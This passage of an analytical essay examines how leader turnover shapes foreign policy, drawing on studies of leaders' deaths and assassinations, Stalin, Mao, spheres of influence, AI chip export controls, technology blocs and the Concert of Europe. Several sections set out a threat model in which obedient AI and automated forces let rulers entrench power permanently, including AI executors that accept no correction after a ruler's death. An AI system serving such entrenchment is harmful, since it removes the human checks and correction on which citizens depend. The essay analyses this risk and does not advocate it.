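A single case cannot show how likely such an ending is or which cause mattered most. Falling growth, a new generation of leaders, knowledge of the West and disloyal officials all came within the same few years. Brooks and Wohlforth may be right that decline made retrenchment probable, but nobody can test what would have happened if Andropov had been in good health in 1985 or a hardliner had become general secretary. Comparing the Soviet Union with China, Cuba and North Korea helps a little, but those countries differed from it in too many ways for the comparison to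 isolate one cause.

Later rulers have also studied the case. In remarks that leaked in early 2013, Xi Jinping complained that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist its fall. Gorbachev ran for president of Russia in 1996 and received about half of one per cent of the vote, according to The Nation's *Mikhail Gorbachev’s New Thinking*. A ruler who knows that story and has an army that cannot refuse orders will probably be slower to try reform than Gorbachev was.

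## Does it matter when rulers die or leave office?

Gorbachev became Soviet leader after three general secretaries had died within 28 months. If medicine had kept Brezhnev healthy for another twenty years, the country would still have been in decline, but Brezhnev rather than Gorbachev would have decided how to respond.

New rulers can change a state's foreign policy for several reasons. They may see the world differently from their predecessors. They may owe their position to different supporters, such as exporters who want trade rather than generals who want weapons. They also find it easier to abandon a failing war or an old quarrel that they did not start.

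### Evidence from sudden deaths

Leaders often lose office during wars and recessions, which might have changed policy anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. For each death they compared economic growth in the five years before and the five years after, and asked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

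"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that a country's economic growth often changed after its leader died in office. It estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five leaders in six, adds at least 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties, though only nine of the deaths fell into that group. In Mozambique, output shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year afterwards.

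Across all 57 deaths, however, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because new leaders did better in some countries and worse in others. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) later found that few individual leaders made a statistically significant difference to growth, so even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to identify the good ones.

Jones and Olken (2007) also used luck in *Hit or Miss*, since chance often decides whether a leader survives an assassination attempt. They searched newspaper archives for attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875 and found 298, including 251 in which the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb. Fifty-nine leaders died. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there, because bad weather had forced him to take a train.

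Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, and the difference remained ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. Successful assassinations made small wars more intense, and there was weaker evidence that they shortened large ones. By contrast, Jones and Olken's study of 57 leaders' natural deaths found no unusual change in conflict, although wars are so rare that the sample may be too small to reveal one.

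Most of these leaders governed small or medium-sized countries, so the results apply only loosely to great powers. But both studies found that individual rulers matter most where institutions constrain them least. An entrenched ruler whose AI carried out every order would have fewer constraints than any past dictator. Permanent rule would therefore end turnover in the kind of state where turnover has made the most difference.

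### Changes of course abroad

Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) used votes in the United Nations General Assembly to compare governments' positions before and after changes of leader. Votes shifted most when the new leader relied on different social groups from the old one, and this happened mainly in non-democracies. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, also found that a change of leader made realignment more likely, especially in non-democracies. He argued that an autocrat represents a few supporters, so replacing the autocrat can change the interests that foreign policy serves.

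*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) also examined alliances, economic sanctions and trade. It covered changes of leader around the world from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. When a leader with different supporters took over, alliances, votes and sanctions stayed steadier in democracies than in non-democracies, while trade shifted in both.

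Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that leaders' decisions about war also depend on how they expect to lose office. Those who expect to lose an election have little to gain from a war and much to lose, while those who fear a coup or a revolution may gamble on war because they could lose everything anyway. An entrenched ruler has no coup to fear and so lacks that motive.

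*Peace through Insecurity*, an earlier paper by the same two scholars, is less reassuring. It examined all leaders between 1919 and 1992 and found that those in danger of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. Goemans's summary of this research, the University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, adds that leaders who lose a war are much more likely to end up in exile, in prison or dead. Entrenchment would make a ruler very secure and remove the danger of punishment at home after a defeat, leaving only the danger from the victor. On this evidence, an entrenched ruler would have less reason to gamble on war but also less reason to fear one, and nobody can say in advance which would matter more.

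A leader's background can also affect the risk of war. *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, draws on the biographies of more than 2,400 leaders between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts. Ordinarily, such a leader is gone in a decade or two. Under permanent rule, the upbringing and career of whoever held power at entrenchment would keep affecting the risk of war for as long as the regime lasted.

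### Stalin's death and the Korean armistice

The Korean War had been close to a stalemate since the middle of 1951, and by 1952 the armistice talks were stuck mainly on whether prisoners could refuse to go home. Stalin was in no hurry to settle. According to Soviet records, he told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, in August 1952 that the war was tying down the Americans and that the North Koreans had lost nothing "except for casualties". Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Two weeks later his successors resolved to end the war, and by the end of the month China had offered a compromise on the prisoners. The two sides signed the armistice on 27 July.

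Many historians who have used the Soviet documents think that Stalin's death removed the main obstacle on the communist side to ending the Korean War. Others give more weight to China's exhaustion and its wish to get on with industrialisation, or to American hints about using nuclear weapons, though it is doubtful that these reached Beijing clearly. Dwight Eisenhower had also replaced Harry Truman in January 1953, and he could more easily settle a war he had not entered. Because two of the four governments that mattered most got new leaders within seven weeks, it is hard to credit either change alone. Still, the speed of the Soviet decision suggests that the war would probably have lasted longer if Stalin had lived.

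### Mao's death and China's opening

The second case is more mixed, because China's diplomatic opening began while Mao was alive. Border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969 convinced him that Moscow was the greater danger, and he invited Richard Nixon to Beijing in 1972. Pressure from a rival changed the policy of a ruler who had been in power for two decades.

China's economic opening had to wait until after Mao's death on 9 September 1976. Within a month, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested the radicals around Mao's widow. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed that April for the second time, returned to office in 1977 and was the dominant leader by the end of 1978. Jones and Olken put China's growth at 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards.

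Historians disagree about how much credit for China's economic reforms belongs to Deng, to Hua, who had already begun importing foreign technology, and to farmers who were quietly dividing up collective land. Few think the reforms could have gone so far under Mao. His death changed China's economy and much of its foreign policy, while the Communist Party stayed in power.

### Fewer rulers, fewer chances

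If a ruler has a 7% chance of leaving office each year, the average reign lasts about 14 years. The table shows what happens in a world of three great powers if that chance falls.

| Yearly chance of change in each power | At least one change in 10 years | At least one change in 50 years | Average wait for the next change anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 89% | More than 99.9% | 5 years |
| 1% | 26% | 78% | 34 years |
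| 0.1% | 3% | 14% | 334 years |

If each rival ruler has a 7% chance of dying or leaving office in a given year, a government that dislikes its rivals' policies can reasonably wait for a successor somewhere. If the chance is 0.1%, waiting is pointless because a change would probably take longer than a human lifetime. Kennan's policy of patient containment depended partly on Soviet leaders being mortal.

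Turnover also brings a wider variety of rulers to power. Suppose one ruler in twenty would be willing to give up a costly rivalry. If the three current rulers stay in power forever, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them would. If each power instead has a 7% chance of changing rulers each year, the chance that at least one power has such a ruler at some point in fifty years is 49%.

### What if dictators did not age?

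Three developments could make rule permanent, and the most obvious is a longer life for the ruler. On 3 September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both then 72, discussing longer lifespans. Putin's interpreter said that repeated organ transplants could make people younger as they grew older, and perhaps immortal. Xi replied that some people predicted lifespans of 150 years in this century. Chinese state television carried the feed, and Putin confirmed the same day that they had discussed longevity. The exchange shows that the two leaders were curious about living longer, but no known treatment can do what Putin described. Transplants do not rejuvenate the rest of the body, and nobody can replace an ageing brain.

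Stalin had similar hopes. His government supported the physiologist Alexander Bogomolets, who also thought people could live to 150 and who died in 1946 at 65.

Stopping rulers from aging might prolong their rule less than one would expect. In the podcast episode *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg described a small statistical model of how leaders lose power. When he removed the effect of age from the model, authoritarian leaders ruled for about four years longer on average, compared with roughly 12 years now. Sandberg said new dictators are in great danger because they have many enemies. The danger falls as they get rid of their competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. But relatively few die at home in bed, and most lose power to powerful people around them.

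Jones and Olken counted 1,184 departures from office across democracies and autocracies. Rivals or rebels deposed the leader in 222 of them, and the leader died of natural causes in 65.

Sandberg's estimate that curing ageing would lengthen the average reign by four years, from 12 to 16, assumes that coups remain possible, which would no longer be true under AI entrenchment. Suppose, for simplicity, that a ruler's risk of losing power is the same every year. An average reign of 12 years then implies a yearly risk of about 8.3%, and 16 years implies about 6.3%, so ageing accounts for about 2 points, or a quarter, of the risk. If loyal automated forces eliminated every risk except ageing, the average reign would be 48 years. In reality, death from old age comes late in life, so a ruler who took power at fifty would more probably last about thirty years. But only ageing would end these reigns,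 and a cure for it would leave nothing inside the country to end them. Longer life and automated forces together are far more dangerous than they would appear from Sandberg's estimate.

An average is also a poor guide to the most durable rulers. Bryan Caplan had told the same podcast that an unageing Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. That implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.3% over the 65 years from Stalin's death in 1953 to 2018. At Sandberg's average risk, Stalin's chance would have been under 2%. Caplan considers succession by far the greatest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

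Sandberg disagreed with Caplan, but Stalin was not an average dictator, since he had survived the dangerous early years and killed most of his possible rivals. But he seemed to be preparing another purge when he died, which would have given his frightened colleagues a reason to act against him. Caplan's 80% is a guess, and it seems too high for a ruler who still depended on human bodyguards. It is much more plausible for a ruler with automated guards.

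The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to a 2025 conference abstract by the political scientist Jacob Nyrup. The possible causes he examined include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power. If dictators have become better at holding on to power, part of the change that AI entrenchment would complete is already under way.

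### Heirs and AI executors

A ruler who cannot avoid death can still try to choose a successor, but heirs often change course or lose power. Francisco Franco named Juan Carlos as Spain's next head of state in 1969, and after Franco died in 1975 the new king helped to restore democracy. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's son ended nearly four decades of martial law in 1987. In China, Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, lost power to Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed. The Kim family has ruled North Korea in a similar way for three generations, but it is an exception among dictatorships.

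Rulers cannot be sure who will succeed them. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, two of the First Emperor's officials hid his death in 210 BC, forged an order for his eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne of Qin. The dynasty collapsed within four years.

AI systems that had learned a ruler's wishes in depth might remove the need for an heir. *AGI and Lock-in* also considers whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would copy the ruler's mind into a computer and let later officials ask it questions.

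Finnveden and colleagues also pointed out that a regime could first secure itself for a few decades and then use that time to extend its life to centuries. Rulers might want the first step for selfish reasons. AGI could compress many years of upheaval into one, so they would need much more stability just to keep power until they died.

The weak point is the transfer of command. A living ruler would probably want to be able to change the AI's instructions, so some procedure for changing them must exist when the ruler dies. Whoever can use that procedure inherits the ruler's power. A forged order could have greater consequences than it had in Qin, because automated forces would carry it out without hesitation. The ruler could prevent this by setting the system to accept no new instructions after the ruler's death, but then no one could correct a mistake discovered later, and the ruler would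 have to trust that the system had understood the instructions.

A long-lived person and an AI executor would also differ as rivals, because the person could have a change of mind. Khomeini, whose religious view of the war with Iraq is said to have blocked peace talks for years, accepted a ceasefire in July 1988, eleven months before he died. Mao changed his mind about the United States in his seventies. An executor that asked only what its founder would have wanted might make a similar change if the founder had been flexible, but would refuse to if the founder had been stubborn. It could learn from a rival's success, as Caplan thinks new Soviet leaders did, only if its instructions allowed it to.

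### What turnover costs

New leaders can also cause wars. *Same as the Old Boss*, a study of what it calls the "turnover trap", argues that a new leader has reason to feign resolve to build a reputation. Rivals who cannot tell whether the resolve is real may then take steps that make war more likely. Khomeini took power in Iran in February 1979, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq that July. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, partly because Saddam thought the revolution had weakened Iran, and the war lasted eight years.

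Agreements can also fail when the person who made them leaves. Barack Obama's government and five other powers reached a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. Permanent rulers would have decades to learn what to expect of one another, and any promise would bind the ruler who made it.

The earlier arithmetic about reformers also applies to aggressors. If one new ruler in twenty would start a war for world domination, there is a 14% chance that at least one of three permanent rulers would do so. With the usual turnover, the chance of getting at least one such ruler over fifty years rises to 49%. Permanent rule lowers this risk because fewer new rulers take power.

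If rulers are never replaced, the character of the first ones also matters more. If one of the original three is an aggressor, the other powers must deter the same person for as long as the regime lasts. The three would probably be more ambitious than most rulers, since each would have just removed every check on their power at home.

Whether turnover is worth its dangers depends largely on whether its worst results can be undone. In the past they usually could be, because a conqueror's successors lost what the conqueror had won. Alexander's empire, for example, broke up among his generals after he died in 323 BC. But an aggressor who used AI to entrench a world empire might leave no chance to undo it, while the next ruler could still reverse a reformer's concessions. Turnover is therefore safest while one ruler's gains can be reversed, and that might stop being true at about the same time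 as AI made permanent rule possible.

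## Would the world harden into spheres and technology blocs?

Permanent rulers who could not safely conquer one another might settle into spheres of influence, with each ruler having the final say in one region. Smaller states inside a sphere usually keep their own flags and governments, but they cannot freely choose their allies or, sometimes, their rulers.

### Why rivals leave a sphere alone

A sphere tends to last when one power cares much more about the region than its rivals do. Suppose a war over a region would do 20 units of damage to each of two powers, and each would have an even chance of winning.

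| Value to A | Value to B | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | +10 | −15 | A has a sphere |
| 60 | 60 | +10 | +10 | Both are ready to fight |
| 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 | Whoever takes it first keeps it |

In the first case, B stays out because it knows A would fight. If B thought the region was worth only 30 to A, it would expect A to back down and might try to take it. Each power therefore needs to know where the line runs and how much the other values what lies behind it.

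Europe after the Second World War came close to meeting these conditions. In Moscow in October 1944, Winston Churchill wrote a list of percentages, and Stalin ticked it. The list gave the Soviet Union 90% of the influence in Romania and Britain 90% in Greece, and split Hungary and Yugoslavia evenly. The even splits had little effect, since the Red Army occupied Hungary and the communists there soon took full control. But when British troops fought Greek communists in Athens that December, Stalin did not object.

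Western governments later showed the same restraint. Eisenhower's party had campaigned in 1952 on liberating Eastern Europe, yet during the Hungarian uprising of 1956 his government let Moscow know that it did not regard these countries as potential military allies. Soviet tanks then crushed the uprising. After the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Lyndon Johnson cancelled a summit, but arms talks began the following year.

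That November, Leonid Brezhnev told a Polish party congress that a threat to socialism in one country concerned every socialist country. Western writers called this claim the Brezhnev Doctrine. It showed Eastern Europeans how far reform could go and the West where interference would mean war. The division kept the peace in Europe, but Hungarians and Czechs suffered for it because no outside power would help them.

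In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which declared Europe's borders inviolable. Soviet leaders accepted clauses on human rights in exchange, and dissidents such as the Charter 77 group in Czechoslovakia then cited those clauses against their own governments. The dissidents won few concessions before Gorbachev abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, but the agreement gave outsiders a standing reason to complain about conditions inside the Soviet sphere.

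### Where the line was unclear

The worst crises came in places that did not fit the division. West Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone, and both sides thought it too important to lose. Stalin blockaded it in 1948, and Nikita Khrushchev demanded in 1958 that Western troops leave. By August 1961, when the East German government built the Wall, more than two and a half million people had left East Germany, many of them through the city. Even then, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at close range in late October at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall, until both sides pulled back. The Wall was cruel to East Germans, but it stopped the flight to the West that had made the city such an urgent problem for the Soviets.

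A sphere of influence can evidently survive an exception if both powers agree on the exception's limits, as they did over Cuba, a Soviet ally about 150 kilometres from Florida. When the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles there in 1962, it and the United States came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Cuba then remained a Soviet ally inside the American sphere for almost thirty years.

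### Burnham's and Orwell's three super-states

In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American writer James Burnham predicted that the world would be permanently divided among three super-states, formed around the industrial centres of the United States, northern Europe and Japan. None would be able to conquer another's centre, so they would fight over the rest of the world.

George Orwell argued in "You and the Atom Bomb", a newspaper column of October 1945, that cheap weapons such as the rifle help ordinary people resist, while expensive ones favour the strong. If the bomb stayed expensive, he wrote, two or three super-states might tacitly agree never to use it on one another. They would be unconquerable and in a permanent state of "cold war" with their neighbours.

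Seven months later, in "Second Thoughts on James Burnham", Orwell was much more critical of Burnham. Burnham had expected a German victory, and Orwell thought this reflected a habit of assuming that whoever was winning would keep winning. Orwell also denied that a slave empire could last. He argued that Hitler made the mistake of attacking the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated because, under the German system, public opinion had no power to prevent it.

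*Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) nevertheless describes a partition that does last. Its argument has four steps:

1. Each super-state is too strong for the other two to conquer, even together.
2. Rulers who cannot lose a war no longer need to be efficient or to respect facts.
3. War still helps them at home, because it uses up wealth that might make their subjects comfortable and independent, and it keeps them afraid.
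4. The super-states therefore fight for ever, in border regions and without taking serious risks.

Nuclear weapons make the first step plausible, but only while they remain secure. In the novel, scientific research has almost stopped. If one power kept improving its weapons, the others would have to respond or risk losing, and the second step would fail as well. A partition among AI powers would need a similar halt in research, or defences that improved as fast as offensive weapons.

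The third step is the weakest. The superpowers did fight in border regions during the Cold War, but the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan made their governments less popular at home. An entrenched ruler would have even less use for a war, since automated police work whether or not people are frightened. If the third step fails, the partition could continue without fighting. That would be safer for everyone outside the border regions, but it would restrain rulers no more than Orwell's version would.

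### How AI ties a client to a supplier

A technology bloc is a group of states tied to one power's chips, models, cloud services and standards. A country can belong to a bloc without a treaty if its ministries and companies have built their work on one supplier's systems. How quickly the supplier could hurt them depends on what they bought.

| What the client uses | What happens if the supplier withdraws it |
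|---|---|
| Chips | Existing chips keep working, but the client cannot add or replace any |
| Cloud computing | Access ends at once |
| A closed model | Access ends at once, along with any service built on it |
| An open-weight model | The client keeps its copy but may get no improved version |

Even the slowest of these losses would matter within a few years. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that could buy no more chips would lose 60% of its share in one year and about 94% in three.

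Standards have a slower effect. Once a country's regulators, engineers and software all rely on one supplier's formats and safety tests, another supplier's products are expensive to adopt. Security ties can also directly determine which supplier a country uses. After pressure from the American government, the Emirati company G42 agreed to give up Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

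### American controls and exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has shifted. In December 2025 Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export office, BIS, stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began reviewing them case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition caps shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

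Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent company (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

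The same rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that would have sorted the world's countries into tiers. But it also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. American-owned companies in those countries are largely exempt.

Some controls are also bargaining chips. The United States has suspended a rule that would extend its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets the suspension to end on 10 January 2027, the same day the US trade truce with China expires.

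While it restricts China, Washington is trying to sell complete AI systems to other countries. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies for its American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI). Each group had to offer everything from hardware and data to models, security and applications. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and chosen deals will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. The programme may change less than it appears to if it approves deals that companies would have made anyway, which *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned against.

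Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of this effort. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026). By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a further declaration by ten countries and a proposed $250 million fund. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, so private contracts will probably bind the bloc together far more than the fund will.

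Membership also gives limited protection against Washington. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and became subject to the new licence requirement less than a year later.

### Regions and networks

The American government has also shown interest in a sphere of the older kind. *How Trump, Xi and Putin want to divide up the world map* (Cook, 2026) reported that the government's National Security Strategy of late 2025 promised to "assert and enforce" a Trump version of the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 policy that told European powers to stay out of Latin America. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, commentators compared the summit to the Yalta conference of 1945.

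The comparison is premature. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the three leaders issued a joint "Declaration Toward Peace" that analysts called vague. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, dismissed the comparison as old thinking about "dividing up spheres of influence". *Why China won't share the world with Trump and Putin* (Feng, 2026) argues that a rising China does not need to share the world and would lose the most from a bargain that cut it off from two-thirds of the world's markets.

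American technology policy does not follow the Monroe Doctrine's geography either. Most founding members of Pax Silica are in Asia and the Pacific, while Brazil, in the region the doctrine claims, now needs licences for American chips. An entrenched American ruler might care more about where chips, memory and machine tools come from than about which countries are nearby.

### What China offers

China has founded a rival institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement creating it, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as China's answer to the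 call of the Global South (the world's poorer countries). China ratified the agreement in November, and its foreign ministry then counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

WAICO's stated aims are broad, and members do not give up American technology by joining. China has few chips to offer them, because Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's and Chinese developers want all of it. China's strongest offer is therefore its open-weight models, which are free to download and run on American chips. These models can win China friends and users, but a country that has downloaded a model no longer depends on its maker, so China cannot yet make other countries as dependent on it as a supplier of chips or cloud services can.

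### The middle powers

Segal describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers that hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain. AI sovereignty means controlling one's own AI, from chips to applications. Segal doubts that it is achievable if the best models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

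Few countries could build everything themselves, so most have to choose among partial strategies. They can join one bloc fully and hope for good treatment, buy from both sides, or pool their money with others in the same position. They can also hold on to something both great powers need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines and South Korea with its memory chips.

Joining a bloc usually means accepting some foreign control. The United States announced plans for a 1,619-hectare Pax Silica site in the Philippines. The Philippine Daily Inquirer editorial *Pax Silica* (2026) called for an open review of the agreement because the announcement gave so few details.

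The experts Brandt and Segal surveyed thought different markets would adopt competing standards for frontier AI. The largest group expected any binding worldwide agreement to start with a deal between Washington and Beijing. Most respondents thought poorer countries would become major players only if AI shifted towards small models that need less energy and computing power, rather than through new alliances.

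### What would harden the line

A supplier would have much more power over a client if it could control hardware remotely. Today a chip keeps working after delivery. In 2025 the American senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require exported AI chips to verify their location, and engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews a licence. Such a licence would let the supplier cut off a chip as easily as a cloud account. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden controls in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing.

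AI could also let a great power police its sphere with less money and fewer troops. The Soviet Union had to subsidise Eastern Europe and station hundreds of thousands of troops there. It sent its own army into Hungary in 1956 partly because many Hungarian soldiers would not fight the rebels. A patron that ran its clients' automated police could put down such a revolt remotely, without an invasion.

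The client's ruler would then be safe from the population but not from the patron, who could order the same police to arrest the ruler. A prudent ruler would therefore prefer a system built at home, or at least an open model running on local machines. The patron would have equally good reasons to forbid either. The outcome would depend largely on whether the client could buy from another supplier.

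### What keeps it porous

Both sides would lose a great deal of trade if the division between them hardened. The United States is pressing China to ease its restrictions on rare-earth minerals, which important industries need, and shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. American cloud companies also lose customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported an estimate that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the November rule.

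Export controls also leak, and restricted chips have reached China in large numbers despite years of enforcement. An American ban has to cover every country through which a chip might travel, so Washington keeps extending its rules to friendly states. Each extension closes a smuggling route but also gives a state such as Indonesia another reason to want a second supplier.

Open models are even harder to contain. The American government is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which suggests that many use them. The best Chinese model is only about three months behind, so a country outside the American bloc can have good software. By Orwell's test, such a model resembles the rifle because anyone can copy it, but running it for a whole government takes thousands of chips, which are closer to the bomb.

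Hedging between blocs has worked before. Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948, accepted American aid and stayed out of both alliances for the rest of the Cold War. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reported that India had signed the Pax Silica declaration, and India continues to buy Russian weapons. But a hedging state needs two patrons that want its support and can supply what it needs. If AI made small states' workers and soldiers less useful, the great powers might stop competing for small states that lacked minerals, energy or a useful location.

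A hard division might also be less permanent than Burnham or Orwell imagined, because their super-states were evenly matched. The American bloc already produces more than half of world output, so it might outgrow a China that was cut off from its trade. This gives China good reason to keep the blocs open to each other. It also gives the United States a reason to divide them that has little to do with wanting a stable partition.

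### Taiwan

Taiwan is the closest parallel today to Cold War Berlin. China claims it, the United States arms it without promising to fight for it, and TSMC makes almost all the world's leading AI chips, most of them there. In the terms of the first table, both powers value the island highly, and neither knows exactly what the other would do.

China's leaders are trying to move the line through diplomacy. At Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. China's state news agency then reported that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). That has been the American position for decades, but repeating it at a summit of the three powers probably gave it more weight for Beijing.

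Taiwan's chip factories deter a war but also make the island worth fighting over. An invasion would probably stop production, since the plants depend on Dutch machines and on chemicals and spare parts from several countries. China would suffer too, but the United States and its allies use far more of the chips, so a Chinese leader who was falling behind in AI might accept the loss.

TSMC is building more of its advanced factories in Arizona. The more of its output comes from there, the less the United States would lose if China controlled Taiwan. That could reduce the risk of war between the great powers by turning the second row of the table into the first. It would also make it easier for an American ruler to trade away the island's 23 million people, as Churchill traded away the Romanians in 1944.

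## Would the powers agree to protect each other's rule?

Rulers who respect one another's spheres of influence only have to stay out of them. In a condominium, they would also have to help one another keep power, for instance by sending troops when another ruler was about to fall. Several of Europe's monarchs tried this after 1815.

### The Concert of Europe

In November 1815, five months after Waterloo, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the Quadruple Alliance. They promised to keep Napoleon's family off the French throne and to meet periodically to discuss the peace of Europe. France joined the meetings in 1818. Historians call the arrangement the Concert of Europe, and its five members did not fight one another until 1854.

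In September 1815 Tsar Alexander I of Russia persuaded the rulers of Austria and Prussia to sign the Holy Alliance, in which they promised to treat each other as Christian brothers and come to each other's aid. Most of Europe's rulers later signed too. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, called it "sublime mysticism and nonsense", and at first it committed its signatories to little.

In 1820 rebellious officers forced the kings of Spain and Naples to accept constitutions, and Austria's foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, feared for Austria's provinces in northern Italy. Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau, now Opava in the Czech Republic, and signed a protocol that November. Under it, a state would lose its place in the European alliance if a revolution changed its government in a way that threatened its neighbours. If the danger was immediate, the powers would bring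 the state back by persuasion or, if necessary, by force.

An Austrian army defeated the Neapolitans in March 1821, restored the king's absolute power and stayed until 1827. In 1823 France sent nearly 100,000 soldiers into Spain to do the same for Ferdinand VII, who ignored French advice to be lenient. The largest intervention came in 1849, when Nicholas I of Russia sent nearly 200,000 troops to help Austria's emperor, Franz Joseph, crush a revolution in Hungary. Nicholas had his own reasons, since Polish generals were fighting for the Hungarians and he feared a revolt in his Polish lands.

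The political scientist John Owen counted about 200 cases since the sixteenth century in which states used force to change or preserve another state's domestic institutions. These interventions cluster in the wars of religion, the years from 1789 to 1849, and the twentieth century. Owen argued that rulers intervene mostly when rival ideologies spread across borders, because a revolution abroad then encourages rebels at home. That explains why monarchs who disagreed about much else cooperated to oppose constitutions.

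Britain refused to sign at Troppau. Castlereagh had argued in May 1820 that the powers formed their alliance to free Europe from French military domination, and never meant it as a "union for the government of the world". He did not mind Austria acting on its own in Naples, but he rejected a general right to intervene. His government answered to a parliament that would not have paid to restore absolute kings. British objections did not stop the interventions in Naples and Spain. They had more effect overseas, where the British navy was dominant, and in October 1823 France disclaimed any intention of helping Spain reconquer its American colonies.

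### What held the Concert together and what broke it

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005) argued that the territorial settlement of 1815 enforced itself. In his account, it gave enough of the powers a stake in keeping it that each could expect the others to resist a violation, so none stood to gain from breaking it. Some historians think the Napoleonic Wars changed what statesmen wanted, but Slantchev argued that the peace did not need such a change.

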